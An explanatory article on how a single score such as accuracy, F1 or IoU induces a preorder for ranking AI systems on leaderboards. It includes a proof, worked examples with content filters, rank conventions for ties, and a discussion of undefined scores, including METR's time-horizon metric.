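# Ranking AI systems with a single score: when the comparison is a consistent preorder

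## Systems, outcomes, scores and orderings

Performance-based ranking means testing several systems on the same task and ordering them from worst to best by their results. In artificial intelligence, it produces the leaderboards developers use to compare models and the final standings of research competitions. Many of these rankings give each system a single score, such as accuracy or F1, and place systems with higher scores higher.

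A general mathematical theory of ranking systems by performance is recent. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) separates three steps that a leaderboard usually combines. An evaluator determines each system's performance, chooses a way to compare performances, and then prefers the system that performs best by that comparison. The first step uses probability theory, and the second uses order theory, the study of relations such as "less than or equal to". The paper uses the word "entity" for what is being ranked because the theory covers devices and procedures as well as models, though "system" is more familiar in AI.

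### Performances

One can describe an evaluation as a random experiment. Take a content filter, a classifier that decides whether a prompt sent to a chatbot is harmful. The experiment draws a prompt at random from a test set, looks up the correct label, runs the filter and records the pair of label and decision. That pair is the outcome of the trial, and there are four possibilities:

- true positive (tp): a harmful prompt that the filter flags
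- false negative (fn): a harmful prompt that it lets through
- false positive (fp): a harmless prompt that it flags
- true negative (tn): a harmless prompt that it lets through

The outcome set Ω is {tp, fn, fp, tn}. A performance P is a probability distribution over Ω. An event is a set of outcomes, and P gives each event a probability. For example, {tp, fn} is the event that the prompt was harmful, and its probability is the share of harmful prompts in the test data. The evaluation function eval assigns each system a performance, P = eval(system).

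Suppose four filters, A to D, run on the same 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. Its performance is therefore 0.08 on tp, 0.02 on fn, 0.02 on fp and 0.88 on tn. These probabilities are exact if the experiment draws only from these 1,000 prompts, but they are estimates if the prompts represent wider traffic.

Different systems can have the same performance. Two filters that each miss 20 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 20 harmless ones have the same distribution, even if they fail on different prompts, so comparing performances cannot distinguish them. One system can also have several performances, because changing the mix of prompts or the labels changes the experiment.

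The choice of Ω also limits which differences between systems can be detected. For two-class classification, Piérard and colleagues describe three options. The coarsest has two outcomes, "correct" and "incorrect". The second splits incorrect results into false positives and false negatives, and the third also splits correct results into true positives and true negatives. Suppose filter C flags 90 harmful and 90 harmless prompts, while filter D never flags anything, and both are right 900 times out of 1,000. On the two-outcome set they have the same performance, with probability 0.9 for "correct" and 0.1 for "incorrect". With three outcomes their performances differ, because C makes 90 false positives and 10 false negatives, while all 100 of D's errors are false negatives. In regression, where a system predicts a quantity, an outcome is a pair of real numbers, the true value and the predicted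 one. Two performances are comparable only if they are distributions over the same Ω.

Piérard and colleagues criticize a "common and detrimental confusion" between performances and numerical scores, and their case for separating the two is partly practical. If an evaluator keeps the whole distribution instead of a single score, they can measure a system once without knowing who will use it. The operator of a children's service may care mostly about harmful prompts that get through the filter, and a team of security researchers about harmless prompts that it blocks. Both can start from the same distribution and weigh its outcomes differently.

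If an operator tosses a fair coin for each prompt to decide whether A or B handles it, the resulting distribution is the average of the two systems' distributions, but the resulting score need not be the average of their scores. Suppose A flags 80 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and B flags 60 harmful and 5 harmless ones. The combination flags 82.5 prompts on average, 70 of them harmful, so about 84.8% of its flags are correct. A alone scores 80% and B alone 92.3%, which average to 86.2%. The two percentages alone are not enough to calculate the correct figure.

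### Scores

A score is a function X that gives a real number to performances. It need not give one to all of them. The set of performances for which it does is the domain of the score, written dom(X). Four scores recur in the literature on classification:

- accuracy = P(tp) + P(tn), the probability of a correct decision
- precision = P(tp) / (P(tp) + P(fp)), the probability that a flagged prompt is harmful
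- recall = P(tp) / (P(tp) + P(fn)), the probability that the filter flags a harmful prompt
- F1 = 2P(tp) / (2P(tp) + P(fp) + P(fn)), which equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall when both are positive

Accuracy is defined for every performance. The other three scores are fractions, and each is undefined when its denominator is zero. Larger values of a score need not be better. For example, the error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is also a score.

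| Filter | tp | fn | fp | tn | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 0.960 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 5 | 895 | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.600 | 0.727 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.643 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0.900 | undefined | 0.000 | 0.000 |

C and D tie on accuracy at 0.900, although their performances on the four-outcome set differ in every entry. C catches nine in ten harmful prompts but raises 90 false alarms. D flags nothing, and it reaches the same accuracy because nine in ten prompts are harmless. D's precision is undefined because its denominator, the number of flagged prompts, is zero.

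A comes first on accuracy and F1, B on precision, and C on recall. Precision and recall rank these three systems in exactly opposite orders. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) observe that the rankings from these two scores often partly contradict each other.

Two scores are the same if they compute the same function, whatever they are called. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* notes that sensitivity and recall are the same function, and cites an analysis of 138 biomedical competitions in which three had unknowingly used two versions of one metric (the usual word for a score in this literature) to compute their rankings. Different functions can also share a name. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes two formulas called "macro F1", a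 version of F1 for tasks with many classes. One averages the F1 of each class; the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Their values can differ by as much as 0.5, and at least one team in a language-processing competition tuned its system to the wrong one. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, documents the same problem with labels such as "accuracy" and "safety score", which often involve different units of analysis and different judges in different benchmarks.

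### How organisers choose scores in practice

Since A, B and C each win under some score, the choice of score may decide the winner. Organisers mostly do not explain that choice. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 such competitions, comprising 549 tasks, held up to the end of 2016. Organisers had used 97 different metrics, about half of them on only one task. They justified their choice of metric in 23% of the tasks and reported how they computed the ranks in 36%.

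Both figures are shares of the tasks, though later papers sometimes repeat them as shares of the 150 challenges. The second makes the reporting look worse than it was, because only 39% of the tasks produced a final ranking, so most of the tasks with no reported method probably had no ranking to explain. The 23% can't be explained in a similar way, because 96% of the tasks named their metrics.

The choice of metric could change the ranking. Many of the tasks concerned segmentation, in which an algorithm outlines an organ or a tumour. A common metric for segmentation is the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the algorithm's outline and the reference outline. A variant ignores the largest 5% of the gaps. Maier-Hein and colleagues recomputed the rankings of the 2015 segmentation tasks with both versions. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten under the original distance ranked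 first under the variant.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up covering 249 medical imaging challenges from 2018 to 2023, but it examines datasets and licences. Opitz provides a better update on the justification of scores, using 42 overview papers from five recent years of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Opitz judged that 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their metric, 14.3% gave a weak one, and 73.8% gave none or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Fewer than a quarter printed a formula. In an earlier SemEval task on the sentiment of tweets, two systems tied for first place on the official score, the average recall over the classes, while the system with the highest accuracy was officially fifth.

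*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest survey for large language models. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Neither percentage is directly comparable with the 23%, because the survey covered somewhat different questions, but both suggest thin justification for the numbers that end up in leaderboards.

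*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) quotes the organisers of one competition, who had to remove duplicate submissions from their leaderboard before computing the final ranking. The organisers planned to investigate ranking procedures based on preorders, so that the ranking would depend less on which teams took part.

### Orderings

One relation is enough to build every comparison between performances. Write P₁ ≲ P₂ for "P₁ is worse than or equivalent to P₂". A relation of this kind may or may not have the following properties:

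- reflexive: P ≲ P for every performance P
- transitive: if P₁ ≲ P₂ and P₂ ≲ P₃, then P₁ ≲ P₃
- symmetric: if P₁ ≲ P₂, then P₂ ≲ P₁
- antisymmetric: if P₁ ≲ P₂ and P₂ ≲ P₁, then P₁ and P₂ are the same performance

A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. An order is a preorder that is also antisymmetric. A preorder is total if any two items are related in at least one direction.

Requiring antisymmetry is too strict for a ranking, because different performances can tie. C and D are different performances with the same accuracy, so C ≲ D and D ≲ C, and comparison by accuracy is a preorder but not an order. Transitivity is harder to do without. Suppose an organiser wants to ignore small gaps and counts one filter as "worse than or equivalent to" another whenever its recall exceeds the other's by no more than 0.2. Then C ≲ A, because 0.9 exceeds 0.8 by only 0.1, and A ≲ B, because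 0.8 exceeds 0.6 by exactly 0.2. But C ≲ B fails, because the gap is 0.3. The rule is reflexive and sounds reasonable, but it isn't transitive, so it cannot support a consistent list.

For any two performances, ≲ may hold in both directions, in one, or in neither. The four cases give the four possible verdicts:

| P₁ ≲ P₂ | P₂ ≲ P₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | P₁ and P₂ are equivalent |
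| yes | no | P₁ is worse than P₂ |
| no | yes | P₁ is better than P₂ |
| no | no | P₁ and P₂ are incomparable |

When ≲ is a preorder, these derived relations behave as the everyday words suggest. Equivalence is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Nothing is worse than itself, and "P₁ is worse than P₂" means exactly that P₂ is better than P₁. "Worse" is also transitive. If P₁ is worse than P₂ and P₂ is worse than P₃, then P₁ ≲ P₃ by transitivity of ≲. If P₃ ≲ P₁ also held, then combining it with P₁ ≲ P₂ would give P₃ ≲ P₂, which contradicts P₂ being worse than P₃. So P₁ is worse than P₃.

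Incomparability differs from a tie, as a common rule of thumb shows. Analysts often plot classifiers by recall and the true negative rate, which here is the share of harmless prompts that the filter lets through. Piérard and colleagues note that, with the share of harmful prompts fixed, such analysts will all call one classifier better than another when it is higher on both rates, but few will choose between them when each is higher on one rate. This rule becomes a preorder if P₁ ≲ P₂ means that P₁ is no higher than P₂ on either rate. The true negative rates of the filters are 0.978 for A, 0.994 for B, 0.900 for C and 1 for D, which is the reverse of their order by recall. All six pairs are therefore incomparable under this rule, including C and D, which are equivalent under accuracy.

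Incomparability is symmetric but not transitive. If another filter, A′, flags 70 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, it is worse than A on both rates. B has lower recall and a higher true negative rate than both A and A′, so it is incomparable with each of them, even though A and A′ are comparable with each other. Being incomparable is therefore different from being tied, because two systems tied with a third must also be tied with each other.

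Three performances form three pairs, and each pair has four possible verdicts, which makes 64 combinations. Of these, 35 violate transitivity, such as the one in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is equivalent to A. The other 29 are preorders, and 13 of them are total because they contain no incomparable pair. A leaderboard that gives each of three systems a number, with ties allowed, always shows one of those 13.

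## How a score induces a preorder

If every system has a score, comparing two systems means comparing two numbers. Some scores are undefined for some performances, though, so a general rule also has to cover performances without a number. Piérard and colleagues give such a rule in the first theorem of their *Foundations* paper. Let X be any score. For two performances on the same outcome set, P₁ ≲ P₂ holds under X if at least one of these conditions is true:

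- equality clause: P₁ and P₂ are the same performance
- score clause: P₁ and P₂ both lie in dom(X), and X(P₁) ≤ X(P₂)

P₁ ≲ P₂ fails in every other case. This relation is called the ordering induced by X, and by the theorem it is always a preorder.

With accuracy as the score, B ≲ A holds because 0.955 is at most 0.960. The converse, A ≲ B, fails because A and B have different performances and 0.960 is greater than 0.955. B is therefore worse than A under accuracy. Under precision, the same steps show that A is worse than B.

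### Proof

A preorder must be reflexive and transitive. The relation ≲ is reflexive because the equality clause gives P ≲ P for every performance P, whether or not X(P) exists.

To prove transitivity, suppose P₁ ≲ P₂ and P₂ ≲ P₃. Each relation holds by either the equality clause or the score clause, so there are four cases.

| P₁ ≲ P₂ holds by | P₂ ≲ P₃ holds by | What follows | P₁ ≲ P₃ holds by |
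|---|---|---|---|
| equality | equality | P₁ = P₂ = P₃ | equality |
| equality | score | P₁ = P₂, so P₁ and P₃ lie in dom(X) and X(P₁) ≤ X(P₃) | score |
| score | equality | P₂ = P₃, so P₁ and P₃ lie in dom(X) and X(P₁) ≤ X(P₃) | score |
| score | score | all three lie in dom(X) and X(P₁) ≤ X(P₂) ≤ X(P₃) | score |

Only the bottom row uses a property of the real numbers, namely that ≤ is transitive. The two mixed rows replace one name for a performance with another. They also show that a chain cannot enter or leave the domain, because two different performances are related only if both have a score. A chain that starts outside the domain can therefore only repeat its first performance.

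Inside the domain of the score, the equality clause is redundant because X(P) ≤ X(P) is always true. Without the clause, the relation would still be transitive but not reflexive, because P ≲ P would fail for every performance that has no score. For example, two filters that never flag anything have the same performance, and their precision is undefined. Without the equality clause, a ranking by precision would treat them as incomparable although their results are identical.

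The proof does no arithmetic with the scores. It would work equally well if X returned letter grades, or anything else with a reflexive and transitive comparison. If X returned the pair of recall and true negative rate, and one pair counted as "at most" another when neither entry was larger, the same proof would cover the rule of thumb under which A to D are all incomparable. Real numbers have one further property: of any two, one is at most the other. The induced ordering is therefore total on dom(X), and there its verdicts match the numbers:

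- P₁ is worse than P₂ exactly when X(P₁) < X(P₂)
- P₁ and P₂ are equivalent exactly when X(P₁) = X(P₂)
- P₁ is better than P₂ exactly when X(P₁) > X(P₂)

### Ties

C and D have different performances but the same accuracy, so the score clause holds in both directions between them. Ties like this are why an induced ordering is in general a preorder and not an order. Whether they can occur depends on the outcome set. If the only outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", accuracy determines the whole performance, so two different performances never tie and accuracy induces an order. With four outcomes, every score that is defined for all performances and varies continuously with the four probabilities has ties. Suppose that such a score gave A, B and C three different values, with B's in the middle. One can gradually change C's performance into A's without passing through B's. The score moves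 continuously from C's value to A's, so at some point it equals B's value, and the performance at that point ties with B.

Four probabilities that sum to one have only three degrees of freedom. Zakharova, Bouwmans and colleagues (2026), in *Event Detection in Videos*, point out that it therefore takes at least three scores to convert a performance to scores and back continuously. They add that the common choice of precision, recall and F1 is not enough, because F1 is a function of the other two.

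The ordering of performances also gives an ordering of systems, in which one system is worse than or equivalent to another when its performance is worse than or equivalent to the other's. Even if no two distinct performances tied, this relation would be only a preorder, not a partial order, because different systems can have the same performance.

### Transforming a score

Doubling every score, or taking its square root, changes the numbers on a leaderboard but not the positions. A function g is strictly increasing if a < b always implies g(a) < g(b). Cheng (2026) proves in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* that applying such a function to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Cheng assumes that no two items tie, but the result also holds with ties. If X(P₁) ≤ X(P₂), then g(X(P₁)) ≤ g(X(P₂)), and if X(P₁) > X(P₂), then g(X(P₁)) > g(X(P₂)). So X and g(X) satisfy the score clause for exactly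 the same pairs, provided that they have the same domain, and the equality clause does not depend on the score.

Conversely, if two scores X and Y have the same domain and induce the same ordering, then Y is a strictly increasing function of X on the values that X takes. Performances that tie under X also tie under Y, so each value of X corresponds to a single value of Y. A larger value of X means a better performance, and therefore a larger value of Y.

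A well-known example involves F1 and intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. IoU is P(tp) / (P(tp) + P(fp) + P(fn)). In the filter example, it is the share of correct flags among all prompts that are harmful, flagged or both. Write t for P(tp) and e for P(fp) + P(fn). Then:

- IoU = t / (t + e)
- 1 + IoU = (2t + e) / (t + e)
- 2 IoU / (1 + IoU) = 2t / (2t + e) = F1

F1 equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), which is the same as 2 − 2 / (1 + IoU). When IoU rises, the subtracted fraction gets smaller, so F1 rises too. Both scores are undefined only when t and e are both zero, meaning every outcome is a true negative. The two scores therefore have the same domain and induce the same ordering.

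| Filter | IoU | F1 | Position under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1 |
| B | 0.571 | 0.727 | 2 |
| C | 0.474 | 0.643 | 3 |
| D | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4 |

A leaderboard that prints both IoU and F1 therefore shows the same ranking twice, and an organiser who combines the two rankings gives that ordering double weight. A leads B by 0.095 in IoU but by 0.073 in F1, so the ordering contains no information about how much better A is.

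The result has four limits that matter in practice.

The function must be strictly increasing. Rounding is only weakly increasing, so it can create ties, although it cannot reverse a pair. Rounded to one decimal place, the accuracies of A and B both become 1.0, and those of C and D become 0.9. Because a rounded score is still a score, rounding is a transitive way to ignore small gaps, unlike the rule that tolerated any difference in recall up to 0.2. However, the boundary is arbitrary. Accuracies of 0.949 and 0.951 round to different values, while 0.951 and 0.999 round to the same one.

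The domain must stay the same. The logarithm is strictly increasing, but it is undefined at zero, so D has an F1 but no log F1. Rewriting a formula can also change the domain. In their paper on precision and recall, Piérard and colleagues compare two definitions of the F-scores, the family to which F1 belongs. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is defined only if there are some true positives, while the single fraction is defined whenever there is some outcome other than a true negative. The two versions agree wherever both are defined, but only the fraction is defined for D, so D is worse than A under the fraction and incomparable with A under the harmonic mean.

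The same function must apply to every performance in the comparison. Standardised precision is the precision a filter would have if harmful and harmless prompts were equally common. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) gives a formula that converts precision into this score using the class priors, which are the shares of positive and negative cases in the test data. On the 1,000 prompts, A, B and C have standardised precisions of 0.973, 0.991 and 0.900, in the same order as their ordinary precisions. Suppose someone tests A on a set that is half harmful, and its recall and true negative rate stay the same. Its ordinary precision is then 0.973, higher than B's 0.923 on the original set, but its standardised precision is still 0.973, lower than B's 0.991. The two scores can therefore disagree when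 class priors differ between performances, although they induce the same ordering when the priors are fixed.

Finally, the result applies to systems with one performance each. Suppose an organiser tests two segmentation systems on two images and averages their scores. The first system has an IoU of 0.5 on both images, and the second has 0.2 on one and 0.85 on the other. The second has the higher average IoU, 0.525 against 0.5. The corresponding F1 values are 0.667 on both images for the first system, and 0.333 and 0.919 for the second, so the first has the higher average F1, 0.667 against 0.626. The two scores give the same winner on each image, but their averages give different winners. Zakharova and colleagues recommend averaging the performances first and then computing the score. Each system then has a single performance, so F1 and IoU must agree.

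### From an ordering to ranks

A competition also has to publish a rank for each system, and a preorder does not say which number two tied systems should get. Piérard and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on this point, so their first axiom sets bounds on the rank instead of fixing it. The axiom requires a ranking to use some preorder on performances and to give every system s a rank that satisfies:

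1 + (number of systems better than s) ≤ rank(s) ≤ (number of systems better than or equivalent to s)

The count on the right includes s itself. Ranks run from 1 (the best) to the number of systems and need not be whole numbers. Any ordering that a score induces can serve as the preorder.

For A, B and C under precision, the bounds leave no choice:

| Filter | Precision | Better | Better or equivalent | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rank |
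|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.923 | none | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.800 | B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.500 | A, B | A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

D is not in the table because it has no precision to compare.

Under accuracy all four filters have a score, and C ties with D. Two filters are better than C, so its lower bound is 3. All four are better than or equivalent to it, so its upper bound is 4. D has the same bounds. Several common conventions fit:

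| Convention for ties | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tied systems share the best available rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| tied systems share the worst available rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| tied systems share the average rank | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| a further rule separates them | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In their work on precision and recall, Piérard and colleagues define the rank of a performance as the number of performances whose score is at least as high. This is the upper bound on the rank, but the choice makes no difference there because they assume no ties.

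Dense ranking, another common convention, can break the axiom because it never skips a number after a tie. Suppose a fifth filter flags every prompt, which gives it an accuracy of 0.100. Dense ranking puts C and D at 3 and the new filter at 4. But four filters are better than the new one, so its rank must be at least 5.

Reflexivity guarantees that the lower bound never exceeds the upper bound. The systems "better than or equivalent to s" include every better system and s itself, so they outnumber the better systems by at least one. Without the equality clause, a system with no score would have a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 0, and no rank could satisfy both.

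Transitivity guarantees that a worse system has a larger rank. If s is worse than t, then every system better than or equivalent to t is also better than s, so the lower bound for s is at least one more than the upper bound for t. The rank of s is therefore larger than the rank of t however the organiser treats ties. The converse fails, because an organiser may rank C third and D fourth even though they are equivalent, so a published list of ranks may not show which systems are tied.

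### Adding and removing systems

Leaderboards constantly receive new submissions, and organisers sometimes remove old ones. Piérard and colleagues argue that neither event should affect the relative order of the other systems, so they require a preorder on performances.

The guarantee follows from the order of the steps. How A and C compare on precision depends only on their performances and the definition of precision, none of which changes when another filter joins the list. Their ranks can still change. If a filter with a precision of 0.85 enters, A drops from second to third and C from third to fourth. If B then withdraws, each moves back up one place. But C is worse than A throughout, so it always ranks below A.

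Equivalent systems are a small exception. The axiom only sets bounds, so an organiser who breaks the tie between C and D with a coin toss could list them in a different order after each new submission. A fixed rule, such as listing the earlier submission first, avoids this. The guarantee also assumes that performances stay the same. If an organiser replaces the test prompts, every filter's performance may change, and A and C can swap places.

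CDnet 2014, a benchmark for programs that detect moving objects in video, used a ranking method without this guarantee. According to Zakharova and colleagues, the organisers ranked the programs separately on several scores and then averaged each program's ranks. Adding a new program can change some of those ranks and not others, so it can reverse the order of two programs whose scores have not changed.

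This happens with the filters if we average their ranks on accuracy, precision and recall. With only A and B, A comes first, second and first, an average of 1.33, and B averages 1.67, so A is ahead. We then add two weak filters, one that flags 50 harmful and 8 harmless prompts and another that flags 40 harmful and 6 harmless ones. Both are worse than B on all three scores, and worse than A on accuracy and recall. Their precisions, 0.862 and 0.870, are higher than A's but lower than B's, so A falls from second to fourth on precision, while its other ranks and all of B's stay the same. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B is ahead.

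The problem also affects research that uses the published ranking. In *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains*, Piérard, Deliège and colleagues (2025) used the CDnet ranking as one way to predict how 40 unsupervised methods would rank on a new video. They had to specify the version of March 11, 2025, because the order of the 40 could depend on which other methods were on the site, including supervised ones outside the study. Average win rates, which measure how often each system beats the others, can be unstable for a similar reason.

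Zakharova and colleagues go too far in concluding that no published claim that one method is better than another can be trusted if it relies on this procedure. If one method beats another on every score in every category of video, its rank is smaller each time, so its average rank is smaller too, whatever other methods enter the competition. The doubt applies only to pairs in which each method wins on some of the scores.

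### How little the theorem requires

The theorem holds for any score X. X does not have to be continuous, increase with the number of correct decisions, or relate to the task. In their paper on tradeoffs between scores, Piérard and colleagues call using a score "nothing more than a trick to induce a preorder". The usual comparison of real numbers is already reflexive and transitive, and a score transfers it to performances.

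The following scores therefore all induce preorders on the filters:

- The error rate induces the reverse of the ordering by accuracy. A makes the fewest mistakes and comes last.
- The share of prompts that a filter flags puts C first, with 180 flags, followed by A with 100, B with 65 and D with none. It does not matter whether any of the flags are correct.
- A score could assign each performance a number drawn at random once and then kept. The resulting ranking is consistent, and it stays stable when filters join or leave.
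- A constant score, which gives every performance the same number, makes all performances equivalent.

Constant scores can arise by accident. One example is chance accuracy, which Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between decisions and labels, uses to correct accuracy for chance. It is the accuracy a filter would have if it flagged the same share of prompts without regard to their content. If half the prompts are harmful and the filter flags a share f of all prompts, chance accuracy is 0.5f + 0.5(1 − f), which is 0.5 for every f. All classifiers therefore tie on balanced data. Piérard and colleagues list chance accuracy as a score in its own right in their review of common classification scores.

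A constant score also satisfies the theory's other two axioms, which concern the task and mixtures of systems. Under a constant score, each of n systems has rank bounds of 1 and n, so an organiser could rank the systems alphabetically without violating the first axiom.

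## Performances for which the score is undefined

Filter D flags nothing, so its precision is undefined, and the ranking by precision in the previous section left it out. The ordering that precision induces still includes D, because it relates all performances on the outcome set, whether or not they have a score. A score can be undefined because its formula divides by zero, or because it is calculated from a fitted curve that the data do not determine.

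### Division by zero

Precision and recall are conditional probabilities. Piérard and colleagues define a family of such scores, which they call probabilistic scores, by choosing an event E₂ and a smaller event E₁ inside it. The score is P(E₁ | E₂), the probability of E₁ among the trials in which E₂ occurs. Its domain is the set of performances with P(E₂) ≠ 0. Several familiar scores have this form:

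| Score | E₁ | E₂ | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | {tp, tn} | Ω | never |
| precision | {tp} | {tp, fp} | the filter flags nothing |
| negative predictive value | {tn} | {tn, fn} | the filter flags everything |
| recall | {tp} | {tp, fn} | the test set has no harmful prompts |
| true negative rate | {tn} | {tn, fp} | the test set has no harmless prompts |
| IoU | {tp} | {tp, fp, fn} | every outcome is a true negative |

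Precision is undefined only for a filter that flags nothing, whereas recall is undefined for every filter if the test set contains no harmful prompts. If an organiser reports results separately for the 900 harmless prompts, recall is therefore undefined for all four filters. A, B and C still have a precision on these prompts, but it is zero because every flag is a false alarm.

On the same 900 prompts, filters A, B and C have an F1 of zero. D makes no mistakes, but its F1 is undefined because all its outcomes are true negatives.

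Even a perfect system can have an undefined score. The positive likelihood ratio, for example, is recall divided by the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags. On the full test set, it is 36 for A and 108 for B. A perfect filter flags no harmless prompts, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

A score can also be undefined on a sample by chance. Suppose a filter flags 0.2% of real traffic. Its precision on that traffic is defined, but it has about a 13.5% chance of flagging nothing in a random sample of 1,000 prompts. If that happens, the organiser cannot estimate its precision from the sample.

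### Scores that come from a fitted curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a score called the 50% time horizon. Its periodically updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines this score as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them in much less than two hours.

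The horizon is a score in the sense used here. One trial draws a task from METR's suite, runs the model on it, and records the length of the task and whether the model succeeded. The performance is the distribution of these pairs, and the horizon is a number calculated from it. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula for the fitted success curve. An equivalent form is:

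probability of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own h and β, and METR chooses the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. A larger β means that the probability of success falls faster as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. If h is one hour and β is 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

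A toy suite with tasks of only two lengths shows when h exists. If both success rates are strictly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting curve passes exactly through them.

| Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 hour |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | about 7.5 hours |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | about 13,900 hours |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | none, because the curve is flat |
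| 1 | 1 | none, because a larger h always fits better |
| 0 | 0 | none, because a smaller h always fits better |
| 1 | 0 | somewhere between the two lengths, but no single best fit |

In the second and third rows, the model succeeds more than half the time at both task lengths, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task. Modest differences in success rates then move the horizon from hours to more than a year. A model that solves every task has no horizon, because for any finite h the curve predicts some failures, and raising h makes the observed results more likely.

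In the last row, a steeper curve always fits better, so there is no best β. Until March 2026, METR's procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, and METR found that correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty would have given the last row a unique horizon of one hour. The horizon of a model that solves everything would still have been undefined, because a nearly flat curve with an enormous h incurs almost no penalty.

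Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon as the task length at which a model's actual success rate equals one half, without assuming the curve in METR's formula. They assume that success strictly falls as tasks get longer, so that the horizon is "always defined". But this assumption guarantees only that there is at most one such length. If success falls from 0.9 on the shortest tasks to 0.6 on the longest, it never reaches one half, and the horizon is undefined. METR's formula avoids this by extending its curve beyond the tasks in the suite, with success approaching zero as tasks get longer.

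A model's success rate may not fall as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. When the curve of success rate against task length is flat or nearly flat, the time horizon may be undefined or very poorly determined.

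### How METR handles the edge of its range

METR can keep models' scores defined by including very short and very long tasks. The tasks in its suite take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. The shortest tasks matter for early models such as GPT-2. METR explains that the long-run trend barely depends on whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, as long as the suite allows an estimate.

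Scores at the upper end are harder to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raises the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new suite cut the upper bound of the confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, soon neared the limit of what the suite can measure again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

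METR tested how much the time horizon estimate depends on individual choices. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than its real record. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Near the point where the score becomes undefined, it can therefore fall when performance improves.

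When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The technology news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long and that METR gives no precise estimates above that threshold. METR has since extended the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November evaluations, which use tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the limit of what can be measured, but a model that solved all of them would again have no finite horizon.

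If faulty tasks kept every model's success rate at 98% or below, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR also thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. Strictly, neither horizon exists, because a curve that never reaches 99% does not cross it, and infinity is not a real number. Treating an undefined horizon as zero changes the ranking, because models that all have a horizon of zero are tied, while models with different performances and no horizon are incomparable.

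A missing score is a separate problem from an undefined score. METR recalculated horizons on the new suite for only 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the old one, leaving out the others for practical reasons, such as a model no longer being available. If METR never ran a model on the new tasks, there is no performance on them to order.

### Comparing performances across the edge

The equality clause and the score clause leave three cases for any pair of performances:

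| Where the two performances lie | When ≲ holds | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| both inside the domain | when the numbers allow it | better, worse or equivalent |
| one inside, one outside | never, in either direction | incomparable |
| both outside the domain | only if they are identical | equivalent if identical, otherwise incomparable |

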